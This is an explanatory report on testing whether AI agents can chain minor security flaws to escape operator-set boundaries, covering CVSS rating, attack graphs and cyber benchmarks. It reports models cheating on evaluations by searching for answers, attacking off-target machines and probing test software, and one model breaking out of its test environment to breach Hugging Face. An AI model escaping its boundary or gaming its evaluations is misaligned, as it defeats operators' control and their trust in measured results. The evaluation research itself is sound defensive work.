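# Testing whether AI agents can combine minor security flaws into an escape

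## What a chain of minor flaws is

In computer security, a chain is a sequence of flaws in which exploiting one gives an attacker something needed to exploit the next. Analysts usually rate flaws one at a time, and they give a low or medium rating to a flaw that does little damage by itself or that an attacker can use only from a hard-to-reach position. An attacker who finds several such flaws that form a chain can sometimes use them to do something that no single one allows.

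Researchers now test whether AI agents can also chain minor flaws. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The tests range from capture-the-flag tasks to cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent proves it has solved a security exercise by retrieving a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attack and defence. One worry behind these tests is that an agent might use minor flaws to escape the environment its operators put it in.

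Some people in the industry already assume that AI agents can combine minor flaws. At a panel discussion reported in GovInsider's *Why AI is making ‘low-severity’ vulnerabilities more dangerous*, Siddharth Deshpande of the security company Palo Alto Networks warns that agents can help attackers link several low-severity flaws and launch complex attacks that run by themselves. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, and the article describes no experiment supporting the warning. The warning may well be right, but testing is needed to establish which models can do this and against which systems.

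### Basic terms

FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports security incident response teams, maintains the main standard for rating vulnerabilities. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) defines a vulnerability, or flaw, as a weakness in a system's behaviour that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or another. An exploit is a technique or program that uses a flaw. A flaw can exist for years without anyone writing an exploit for it.

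A minor flaw is one that an analyst would rate low or medium in severity if judging it alone. A privilege is a right to do something on a system, typically to read, write or run files. An ordinary user has few privileges, and an administrator has nearly all.

A trust boundary is the line between two areas with different security rules, such as the line between a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) and the real machine that hosts it. An agent escapes when it reaches systems or data outside the boundary its operators set for it, even if it only reads one unimportant file and does no damage. An agent that takes full control of a machine it has permission to attack has not escaped.

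FIRST's glossary still defines an attacker as a human. This makes little practical difference, since none of the metrics used to calculate a flaw's basic score depends on who or what carries out the attack.

### How analysts rate a single flaw

Analysts usually rate a flaw's severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), they assign values to a fixed set of metrics for one flaw and get a base score from 0 to 10.

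Five of the metrics describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. They cover:

- how close the attacker must be, from anywhere on the internet to physically touching the device
- whether the attacker must defeat built-in defences
- whether the attack depends on particular conditions in the running system
- what privileges the attacker must already hold
- whether some other person has to take part, for instance by opening a file

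The remaining base metrics describe impact, meaning the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The analyst rates each loss as high, low or none, once for the system that contains the flaw and once for any other systems it affects. A flaw in a virtual machine that exposes files on the host, for example, counts as harming a second system. CVSS can therefore record an escape if a single flaw is enough to achieve it.

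*Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists scores from 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 to 10.0 as critical. FIRST kept these ranges in version 4.0 but rebuilt the scoring system. It sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups, had experts compare the groups, and ranked them with the Elo algorithm, which is also used to rank chess players. Five members of the CVSS working group then marked where they thought each band should end, and FIRST averaged their answers. Because the line between a minor flaw and a serious one is an average of expert opinion, a flaw close to it could easily have landed on the other side.

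Two rules in the standard strongly affect how chained flaws score. A flaw scores lower the more privileges an attacker needs beforehand, and the analyst does not consider how the attacker might get them. A flaw that only a logged-in user can exploit therefore scores lower, even if a neighbouring flaw lets anyone log in.

The other rule limits impact to what the analyst is confident an attacker can achieve with this flaw. FIRST's guide illustrates it with a web server that reveals the administrator's password to any stranger who sends the right request. The analyst counts only the loss of confidentiality, because nobody has established that the stranger has anywhere to use the password. If the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine, and so can log back in as administrator, the same disclosure counts as a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Neither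 of these flaws is minor, but the example shows that a rating can depend on the circumstances around a flaw, which the analyst leaves out unless the flaw's description includes them.

FIRST says the base score measures severity, not risk, and that organisations should adjust it for current threats and their own systems. NVD publishes only base scores, leaving the adjustments to whoever runs the system.

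### What the standard advises about flaws used together

FIRST defines "vulnerability chaining" as exploiting several vulnerabilities in sequence, where at least one exploit towards the end depends on an earlier one having succeeded. Its guide has a section on chaining, as did its guide to CVSS version 3.1. FIRST explains there that CVSS exists to rate individual vulnerabilities, and that chaining is offered as guidance for analysts, not as a formal metric.

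An analyst scoring a chain should list each flaw with its own score and then give a combined score for the whole chain. The combined score uses the least restrictive exploitability values and the most severe impact values found among the flaws. The analyst may also name general kinds of flaw that often combine with the ones listed, which warns users without telling attackers much.

In the guide's worked example, vulnerability A gives complete control of a machine but requires a local account with low privileges. Vulnerability B lets a remote attacker without an account run code with limited effect, if a user of the machine takes an action the attack needs. Exploiting B gives the attacker the local access that A requires, so the chain from B to A has the exploitability of B and the impact of A, and lets a remote attacker take complete control.

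This is sensible, but A is not a minor flaw, since an identical set of metric values scores 8.5, which is high, elsewhere in the same guide. A flaw can get a modest rating because the attacker needs something first or because its impact is small, and the rule corrects only for the first reason. If three flaws each have a low impact, the most severe impact among them is low, so the combined score will be low too, no matter how far the three together get the attacker. An analyst could ignore the rule and score the whole chain as a single flaw, but the guide does not describe how to do that.

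### Attack graphs

Researchers had a better notation for chains well before CVSS existed. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) proposed drawing the routes through a network as a graph and looking for routes that were likely to succeed or took the attacker little effort. Red teams, who attack a network on its owner's behalf, were drawing such diagrams by hand, and over the following years several groups tried to generate them automatically. *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis* (Ammann, Pamula and colleagues, 2005) calls one chain of exploits an attack path and the set of all possible paths an attack graph.

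Every step in a chain requires certain conditions and creates others. A step becomes possible once earlier steps have created all the conditions it requires. A path exists when steps linked this way lead from the attacker's starting position to the goal.

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) formally defines an attack graph as G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ, L). S is a set of states, where each state is a complete list of the relevant facts at one moment: which services are running, which machines can reach which, and what privileges the intruder has on each. τ is the set of transitions between states. S₀ is the set of starting states, Sₛ is the set of states in which the intruder has reached the goal, and L labels each state with the facts that hold in it. A transition typically corresponds to one "atomic attack", whose preconditions hold in the state before it and whose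 effects hold in the state after it. An attack is any sequence of transitions that starts from a state in S₀ and ends at a state in Sₛ.

They built the graph with a model checker, a program that searches a formal description of a system for ways to break a stated rule. Their rule was that the intruder never gains administrator privileges on a database machine without setting off an alarm. Each way of breaking this rule is a successful attack, and the graph contains all of them.

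Jha and colleagues first tried a network with two target machines behind a firewall and four kinds of atomic attack. When they removed the attack that remotely exploited a memory flaw, the intruder could still reach the database but could no longer avoid the alarm. Removing any one of the other three kept the intruder from reaching the database at all. They then added two machines, four more kinds of attack, several new flaws and a more flexible firewall, and the attack graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. A list of flaws sorted by severity doesn't show how they combine, and a person checking combinations by hand would miss most of them.

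Attack graphs were hard to use in practice from the start. Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, found that no system up to then had analysed a network of more than 20 machines. Someone had to write down the conditions and effects of each flaw by hand, which took between ten minutes and two hours per flaw, according to one thesis they reviewed. The fastest published algorithm also assumed that no step ever prevents another, but in a real attack a clumsy exploit can crash a service that the next step depends on.

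### An example with three flaws

Suppose an agent is working on a machine inside a boundary. The agent can contact an internal directory and a login service, and a file store is outside the boundary. There are three flaws, labeled N (name), I (identity) and P (permission).

| Flaw | What it needs | What it creates |
|---|---|---|
| N: the directory reveals too much | A connection to the directory | Knowledge of one account's name |
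| I: the login service checks too little | The name of an account | The identity of that account, with basic rights |
| P: the file store admits too many | The identity of any account | Permission to read some files beyond the boundary |

An analyst could defend rating each flaw as minor. N reveals one name, which is hardly secret. I provides an account with basic rights, but only to someone who already knows what to ask for. P exposes a limited set of files, but only to someone who already has an account. Used in order, the flaws take the agent from having no identity to reading files outside its boundary, which is an escape. Combining the scores by FIRST's rule would remove the prerequisites but leave the impact low, because no single flaw has a higher impact.

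Removing any one of the three flaws blocks the path. Without N, the agent has no name to give the login service. Without I, it knows a name but can't use it. Without P, it has an identity that gives it no new access.

Jha and colleagues call a set of attacks critical if the intruder cannot reach the goal without using at least one of them. Here the only path to the goal uses N, I and P, so {N}, {I} and {P} are each critical.

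If a fourth flaw, D, makes a different service reveal the same name, the agent has two paths, {N, I, P} and {D, I, P}. Fixing I or P still blocks both, but fixing N alone no longer helps because the agent can get the name through D. A defender who wants to keep the name from the agent has to fix both N and D. The smallest critical set is obvious in a graph this small, but Jha and colleagues show that finding it in general is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. Their approximate method repeatedly picks the attack that appears in the most remaining paths.

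A claim that a fix breaks the path depends on how complete the list of paths is. Lippmann and Ingols criticise one of the most capable tools of the period for leaving paths out. In a worked example, the tool's analysis concluded that removing a file-copying program from a web server would protect a machine further inside the network. They reply that an intruder who already controls the server has many other ways to bring files onto it. The tool's graph omitted these, so the fix would not have protected the machine.

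### Three cases that people confuse

In a long, successful attack, an agent may have combined several minor flaws, exploited one serious flaw in many stages, or taken many ordinary steps through a weak network. Only the first is chaining, but the other two are often easy to mistake for it, and all three can appear as a long path in an attack graph.

*Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken*, an article from HackerOne, describes a real combination of minor flaws like the three-flaw example. A security tester recalls three findings that looked unimportant on paper, rated medium, low and informational. Together they gave the tester credentials for the client's cloud environment, and the final report listed them as a single critical finding. The case fits the definition exactly, though the article's wider argument about how companies should set priorities deserves some caution because HackerOne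 sells security testing. The hard part of such an attack is noticing that what one flaw provides, useless on its own, is what the attacker needs to exploit another.

Exploiting one serious flaw can take just as long. For example, a memory error in the core of an operating system might give complete control to anyone who could exploit it reliably, but doing so might take dozens of steps to defeat the system's defences. FIRST treats these defences as part of the flaw's attack complexity, so the analyst still records one vulnerability with one score, and the vendor fixes the problem by repairing one error. An agent that succeeds has shown skill at developing exploits. If it needed a separate flaw to get past one of the defences, it has built a chain, but one that includes a serious flaw, much like the worked example in FIRST's guide.

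The third case may involve no exploit. An agent finds a password in a file, uses it to log in to another machine, finds a second password there and carries on. The remote login in the network that Jha and colleagues modelled is such a step. They note that regular users do this legitimately every day, and they count it as an atomic attack only because it moves the intruder closer to the goal. An agent that crosses a network this way has not combined flaws, though it has shown persistence and an ability to find its way around, which can be enough to do harm.

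It isn't always clear what belongs in this last category. FIRST tells analysts to treat a manufacturer's default password that nobody changed much like one permanently fixed in the software, which is a flaw they can score, but it might also look like an ordinary weakness of the network. Two careful people could therefore watch the same run and disagree about whether one of its steps used a flaw.

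Reviewers who disagree about a run can at least make the disagreement specific by going through the run one step at a time. For each step, they can ask whether it used a flaw or only a permission the agent already had, how an analyst would rate that flaw alone, and whether the agent would have reached the goal without it. A run combines minor flaws if at least two steps used distinct flaws, no flaw was rated above medium, and removing either of those flaws would have kept the agent from the goal. The total number of steps does not matter, so a run of three hundred steps through a poorly maintained network could qualify as well as the three-step example.

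## Deciding what the test must show

Reviewers can judge a run step by step only if the evaluator has planned for it. Before building anything, the evaluator has to decide what to tell the agent, where to start it, which flaws to give it and which other tests to compare the result with. A success can mean different things depending on these choices.

### Ability or inclination

A test can measure an agent's ability to combine flaws when asked, or its inclination to do so unasked, for example when it meets an obstacle during ordinary work. To test ability, the evaluator states the goal openly, provides suitable tools and runs the model without safeguards (the refusals or filters that limit cyber misuse in public use). To test inclination, the evaluator assigns a harmless job and leaves a way past the boundary without mentioning it.

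It makes sense to test ability first, because an agent that can't escape when told to is unlikely to do so on its own. Success in an ability test doesn't show whether the agent would try to escape without being told to. Failure is reassuring only if the agent tried, and a score alone doesn't distinguish a refusal from a lack of skill.

A test of ability sometimes reveals inclination by accident. *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam* (Huang, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that one of its models, told to take a hacking benchmark, broke out of the test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face to get the answers, which nobody had asked it to do. But the model was already doing a hacking exercise, and one incident gives little idea of how often an agent doing office work would behave the same way.

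### Known or unknown flaws

If the test uses known flaws, the evaluator can rate them in advance and check automatically whether the agent exploited each one, but the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. A test with unknown flaws shows whether an agent can discover something new, which is closer to the threat people worry about, but the evaluator can't rate a flaw until it has been found.

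*ExploitGym* (2026) takes the first approach. In each of its 898 instances, the agent receives a real flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to produce a working exploit. A second AI agent then judges whether the exploit used that flaw or an easier one. A test of chaining needs the same check for every flaw in the chain.

Evaluators can also use known flaws and withhold what is known about them from the agent. The benchmark in *AgentXploit* (2026) has 72 instances from 12 software projects, and each instance can run in three modes. In one, the agent only analyses the code. In another, it gets an accurate description of the flaw and has to exploit it. In the main mode, which is end to end, the agent must find and exploit the flaw without its identifier, its description or discussions of the fix. If an agent succeeds with the description and fails without it, it probably failed to find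 the flaw.

A sensible compromise for testing chaining is to put known kinds of flaw into an unpublished environment. The agent may recognise each flaw, but it can't have read how they connect.

### Starting access and hints

An agent can start outside a network or from a foothold, meaning some access that the evaluator gives it. Starting outside is more like a real intrusion, but if the agent never gets in, the evaluator learns nothing about the later links. A foothold is the natural choice for testing escape, since the agent already runs inside the boundary. SandboxEscapeBench, a test of escape from containers, gives the agent a foothold. But a foothold with too much access removes links. In the three-flaw example above, an agent that starts with an account does not need N, the flaw that reveals an account's name, or I, the flaw that turns the name into an identity.

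Hints raise a similar difficulty, because they make it easier to see where an agent fails but also supply part of the solution. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of starting access with three levels of hints. One set of tasks contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, which the agent attacks from outside. The other has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, where the agent starts at an entry point and works inwards.

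| Hint level | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The entry point's address |
| 1 | Also which pages have flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the kind of flaw on each page | Also particular known flaws and other hints |

The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks without the extra hints and 33.0% with more concrete hints. On the company networks, its success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. Once it knew where to look, the agent could evidently exploit the flaw in many of the web tasks it had failed at first. But even with the hints, it did not solve most tasks in either set, which suggests that finding flaws was only part of the problem.

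*ExploitBench* (2026) measures the effect of help separately from its main result. Its agents get a known flaw in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the patch that fixed it. In a second set of runs, they also receive coaching that adapts to their progress. The coaching could save time and money, but a lack of it did not appear to be what kept models from reaching the harder stages. Perhaps hints matter less when the agent already knows the flaw.

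An evaluator interested in chaining could give the agent a list of every flaw without saying how they fit together. The list would need to be out of order, because the right order would give away most of the answer. If an agent that had been failing now completes the chain, it was probably having trouble finding the flaws. If it still fails, it is having trouble exploiting or connecting them.

### Whether to plant a path

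A planted path is a route to the goal that the test's designers deliberately built in. It guarantees that the task is solvable and lets the designers choose every step, which makes it the obvious way to test combinations of minor flaws. But it makes the test less realistic, because an attacker in real life doesn't know whether any route exists. An agent that suspects a planted path has good reason to keep looking long after a real attacker would have given up.

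If the designers plant no flaws, a successful escape is better evidence about real systems. But we can learn very little from a failure, because there may have been no escape route to find.

An agent could reach the goal of a chaining test without following the planted path, by using a single serious flaw that the designers overlooked. Liu, Dai and colleagues report that their agents found valid flaws outside the benchmark's list, including a previously unknown one in the image-generation program ComfyUI.

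### Why completing a chain is not enough

Even if an agent exploits N, I and P in sequence and reads the files beyond its boundary, the evaluator still can't tell how good it is at combining minor flaws. Exploiting each flaw also takes skill, and the way from one flaw to the next may have been obvious. A failure is just as hard to interpret, since the agent may have seen the whole plan but got stuck exploiting P.

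The evaluator therefore has to test each flaw separately as well, supplying what the agent needs to exploit it. For I, the agent gets an account name, and for P it gets an identity. Suppose it exploits N in 90% of runs, I in 80% and P in 50%. If success on one flaw is independent of success on the others and connecting them takes no extra skill, the agent should complete the chain in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of runs. A result near 36% would mean that its failures came from the individual flaws. A result of 10% would mean that the agent does worse when it has to find, remember and connect the pieces itself. Independence is a rough assumption, since the same weakness might spoil several steps, but the baseline is still useful.

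Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, show that finding flaws and combining them can come apart. They ran 15 automated hacking systems twice each on a web exercise that required combining a file-upload flaw with a flaw in how the site loads files and templates. All 15 used the same model, DeepSeek v3.2. Researchers then read the logs of the 30 runs:

- in 10, the agent missed at least one of the flaws
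- in 11, it found them all but did not combine them
- in 4, it tried to combine them and went wrong
- in 5, it completed the chain

So the agent completed the chain in only a quarter of the 20 runs where it had found everything. The logs also contain details that a score would not show. One success was close to luck. One of several parallel attempts uploaded a file, which kept the site's upload feature on record, and another attempt that had run into trouble used that record to work out the combination. In one failed run, the agent carried out the key combination but mistook its own test text for the flag.

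Peng and colleagues then put a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, into three of the simpler systems. None of the three had completed the chain before, but all did with Opus. Five of their six earlier runs had already found every flaw, so most of the improvement came in what the systems did after finding the flaws. Opus may have been better at exploiting each flaw rather than at combining them, and nobody can rule that out without testing the flaws separately. The flaws were also not clearly minor, since an attacker who can upload any file can sometimes take over a server that way alone.

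### Rating each link beforehand

An evaluator who wants to claim that an agent combined minor flaws needs a severity rating for each flaw before the runs begin. Once a flaw has helped an agent escape, it is hard to call it minor. The three findings in HackerOne's account, for example, ended up as a single critical finding. Ideally, the analyst who rates the flaws doesn't know how they connect.

Some links in a chain are features working as intended, so they have no severity to rate. In *ChainAgent*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 386 public exploit chains against web applications and counted 857 components, or slightly more than two per chain. Of these, 808 were flaws and 49 were features, and about one chain in eight included a feature. A feature can make a flaw serious, for instance when an attacker uses the flaw to change a stored setting and the application later acts on that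 setting as its developers intended. The evaluator can list the feature as a step but shouldn't count it as a minor flaw, so a chain of one flaw and one feature doesn't meet the definition used here.

The chain as a whole needs a separate rating from its individual flaws. FIRST's rule for combined scores keeps the impact low when every flaw has a low impact. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) avoids this in a healthcare example by basing the impact on the attacker's goal. It bases the attack path's exploitability on known flaws that resemble its steps, then applies the usual CVSS formula. An evaluator using a method like this could report low ratings for the individual flaws and a high rating for the outcome without contradiction.

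### PACEbench

The published design that comes closest to the comparison is PACEbench, from October 2025. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, object that most capture-the-flag tasks tell the agent which machine is vulnerable. They built 32 scenarios of four kinds out of real, publicly known flaws:

- **Single (17 scenarios):** one flaw on one machine.
- **Blended (7):** several services that the agent can reach directly, not all of which need be vulnerable. One scenario has one vulnerable service and two safe ones, another has three and two, and in the remaining five every service is vulnerable.
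- **Chained (5):** three flaws each, arranged so that the agent has to get through one machine to reach another.
- **Defended (3):** a simple flaw behind an up-to-date web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests.

All 15 flaws in the chained scenarios also appear in single-flaw scenarios, so the benchmark tests each flaw both alone and in combination. In one chain, however, the designers fixed the part of the second flaw that would have let an agent bypass the login, so the agent has to use a password obtained through the first flaw. The second flaw therefore differs slightly from the version tested alone.

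Each model had five attempts at each scenario, with up to 80 steps for single flaws and 150 for everything else, and only its best attempt counted. Models proved success by retrieving flags generated for that run, so they got no credit for the flags they often made up. The total score is 0.2 × single + 0.3 × blended + 0.3 × chained + 0.2 × defended, where each part runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Single | Blended | Chained | Defended | Total |
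|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.412 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.241 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.353 | unclear | unclear | 0 | unclear |
| o4-mini | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.118 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.059 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini's published blended and chained scores don't add up to its published total of 0.185, so at least one of them must be wrong.

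Liu, Huang and colleagues concluded that the seven models they tested could handle some isolated flaws, did much worse in complex settings and could not get past any of the firewalls. Newer models have since overtaken all seven, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The test's design still matters, as does the question of what the lower scores on chained flaws mean.

The drop in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, from 0.412 on single flaws to 0.267 on chains, is no evidence that it was bad at combining flaws. The chained score includes partial credit, and 0.267 would correspond to 4 flags out of 15 if each chain has one flag per flaw. An agent with a 0.412 chance on every flaw and no trouble connecting them would on average get the first flag in 0.412 of chains, the second in 0.412² and the third in 0.412³. That averages to about 0.22, slightly below Claude's score. The same calculation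 gives about 0.14 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.067 and 0. Differences of one or two flags are too small to prove anything, and with only five chains any confidence interval would be wide.

The explanation for the blended scores is also doubtful. Liu, Huang and colleagues attribute the scores to safe machines distracting the agents, and cite a flaw that several models could exploit on its own but none could exploit in a blended scenario. But they describe every service in that scenario as vulnerable, so having several targets at once may have been enough to cause the failure.

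Refusals and software also affected the results. Some OpenAI models occasionally returned empty plans when words like "attack" came up often. DeepSeek-R1's score of zero may reflect its safety training or an unreliable service, and Liu, Huang and colleagues treat it as an outlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chained score was 0.20 lower when they ran it in a different agent program. Such a benchmark therefore measures a model together with the program that runs it.

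PACEbench's main gap for testing minor flaws is severity. It rates most of its flaws by the share of human practitioners who exploited them, which ranges from about 30% to 86%. That measures difficulty, but a flaw that is easy to exploit can still do severe damage. Seven of the 17 flaws are listed as letting an attacker run code on the machine, which few analysts would call minor.

### Attack trees and whole attacks

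PACEbench's chains each follow one intended route. The security company Irregular describes a more flexible design in *CyScenarioBench*, an undated working draft. It organises scenarios as attack trees, which are diagrams of the different ways to reach a goal. Like the attack graphs described earlier, the trees record what each step requires and which other steps it depends on. The designers study real incidents, extract the attackers' decisions and constraints, turn them into trees and build new environments to match. They also note the skills each step takes.

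The benchmark tests agents at three levels. At the task level, the agent performs a single step. At the path level, it follows one branch of a tree through several steps. At the campaign level, it faces a full simulated attack with several possible routes. Because the tree records the dependencies between steps, an evaluator can see whether an agent attempted a step before meeting its requirements or followed a dead-end branch.

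Irregular reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to do them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. Comparing single and combined performance should detect this effect. Irregular gives no scores, though, and keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't check how large the effect is. Irregular also acknowledges that its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

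Google DeepMind's framework has a broader aim. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators test exploitation heavily and neglect other phases of an attack, such as gathering information or avoiding detection. They use "attack chain" to mean the full sequence of phases, from first reconnaissance to final goal, so a chain in their sense may contain only one flaw or none.

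"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws on more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and selects seven typical attacks, including phishing and malware. For each attack, it looks for bottlenecks, the phases that take the most time, effort or expertise. A model that makes a bottleneck much easier could change who is able to carry out the attack, while one that speeds up an already easy phase changes less. This is a strong reason to examine the whole attack before choosing what to test.

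It is less helpful for measuring whether an agent can combine flaws, because the framework then tests the bottlenecks with separate challenges. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now long out of date, solved 11 of 50 private challenges: both introductory ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. These results don't show whether it could have carried an attack from one phase to the next.

### The missing benchmark

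No public benchmark appears to both fix the severity of every link in advance and compare an agent's performance on the separate flaws with its performance on the chain, as the question requires. None of the better-known ones does, though an obscure one may. PACEbench allows the comparison but rates difficulty rather than severity. CyScenarioBench has suitable levels, but its published description doesn't mention severity ratings for the steps. BountyBench, a set of tasks based on flaws that companies paid researchers to find, does record severity. Stanford AIMS Lab lists one of its flaws at 7.1, just inside the high band, but that rating is for a single flaw, not a link in a chain.

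Adding severity scores to PACEbench wouldn't be enough to test whether agents can combine minor flaws, because too many of its flaws are serious. Its structure would work well with different flaws. A designer would need flaws that analysts had already rated low or medium, separate tests of each, and many more than five chains, each built so that fixing any one flaw blocks the goal.

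## Capture-the-flag and single-exploit tests

No one has yet built a benchmark for chaining minor flaws, so most of the evidence about AI agents comes from simpler tests. In these, the agent solves one self-contained security exercise or exploits one known flaw, which is roughly equivalent to one step in a chain. Scores have risen so quickly that several of these tests can no longer distinguish between the best models.

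### How a capture-the-flag task works

The designer of a capture-the-flag task sets up a target, such as a website, a compiled program or an encrypted file, with at least one weakness. The designer then hides the flag, a string of letters and numbers, where the agent should be able to get it only by using the weakness. The agent receives the goal, some tools (usually including a command line) and a token budget, which limits how much text it may read and write. It tries something, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it runs out of budget or submits a string that a program confirms is the flag.

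A hidden string makes scoring reliable because nobody has to judge the attack. An agent has almost no chance of guessing a long random flag, so a correct answer shows that it reached the flag somehow. An agent that wrongly reports success gets no credit. If the designer generates a new flag for every run, a model also can't pass by repeating one from a published solution.

A correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets a scope and rules for each task and counts breaking them as cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model analysed tried to cheat in some runs. Agents commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target or probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model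 tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs).

These rates count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the logs may have missed some. AISI staff also review logs by hand before publishing a capability result, and they know of no published score inflated by cheating. Automatic scoring saves less work than it seems to if people still have to read the logs to see how the agent reached the flag.

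### The AISI suite

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's set of 95 of these tasks, which has four tiers of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* equates apprentice level with less than a year of experience and expert level with ten years or more. Harder tasks take more steps and give the agent more places to look, according to AISI's description in Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*.

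AISI built the advanced tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. They include working out what a compiled program does, exploiting memory errors, breaking encryption and unpacking disguised malware. In The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 solves 99% of practitioner-level attempts, and every leading model had fully solved the basic tasks by February 2026. The expert tier still separated models that spring:

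| Model | Success rate on expert tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

A few weeks earlier, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had reported a score of 73% on expert tasks for Mythos Preview, not 68.6%. Neither Digital Watch nor The Decoder explains the change. AISI may have repeated the runs, changed some tasks or corrected some scores. A newer version of the model is unlikely to explain the drop, since the one AISI later received did better on its cyber tests.

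The difference is small in any case. All the expert-level percentages reported to one decimal place fit a tier of 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If that is how AISI ran the test, 68.6% is 72 successes in 105 attempts and 73% is 77, a difference of five attempts. GPT-5.5's score moved by the same amount in the other direction. OpenAI's safety report on the model quotes an AISI result of 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 percentage points. With margins that wide, this tier's results can't show which of the two models is better.

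OpenAI also quotes the share of expert tasks that GPT-5.5 solved at least once in five attempts, which was 90.5% (19 of 21). An attacker who can retry freely would care more about this figure than about the average.

The token budget also affects the scores. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the advanced tasks, and performance was still improving at that limit. In mid-2026, AISI reported that raising such caps changes both agents' measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve. Failing a task within the budget therefore doesn't show that the model can't do it.

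The suite is starting to run out of hard problems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates or measures how long each task takes a human expert. Six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes about twelve. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate the task length at which they become unreliable. GPT-5.5 still failed more than a quarter of its expert-tier attempts, so the tasks that take people longest are evidently not the ones it fails most often.

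The research group Epoch AI gathered scores from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, some of them new or private, for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the older public benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag competition tasks, and CyberGym, in which agents try to crash programs through 1,507 known flaws. A benchmark can saturate below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty, and Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw.

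### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* includes enough difficult flaws to leave room for improvement. Of its 898 instances, 520 are in ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Its exploit has to run code with rights it shouldn't have. Each target contains a newly generated flag that only such code can read.

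A run counts as a success only if the agent captures the flag and the AI judge finds that it used the assigned flaw. For the main results, the researchers turned off the targets' standard defences, disabled the models' safeguards and gave each agent one attempt of up to two hours. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. The defences include placing programs at unpredictable memory addresses and confining V8's data to an isolated area.

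| Result | Mythos Preview in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | GPT-5.4 in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags captured | 226 | 210 | 65 |
| Successes | 157 | 120 | 54 |
| – ordinary programs | 107 | 71 | 38 |
| – V8 | 38 | 27 | 15 |
| – Linux kernel | 12 | 22 | 1 |
| Successes repeated with defences on | 45 | 21 | 3 |

No other configuration had more than 15 successes. Mythos Preview came first overall, but GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many kernel tasks, which the researchers consider an especially important sign of advanced skill. Kernel memory is hard to predict because everything on the machine shares it. Many kernel flaws also depend on exact timing, and it is hard to tell from a crash what went wrong.

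Mythos Preview captured 69 flags without using the assigned flaw, and GPT-5.5 captured 90 that way. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. In a few runs, it concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched elsewhere in the program. The main score counts all these captures as failures, although they would be just as useful to a real attacker.

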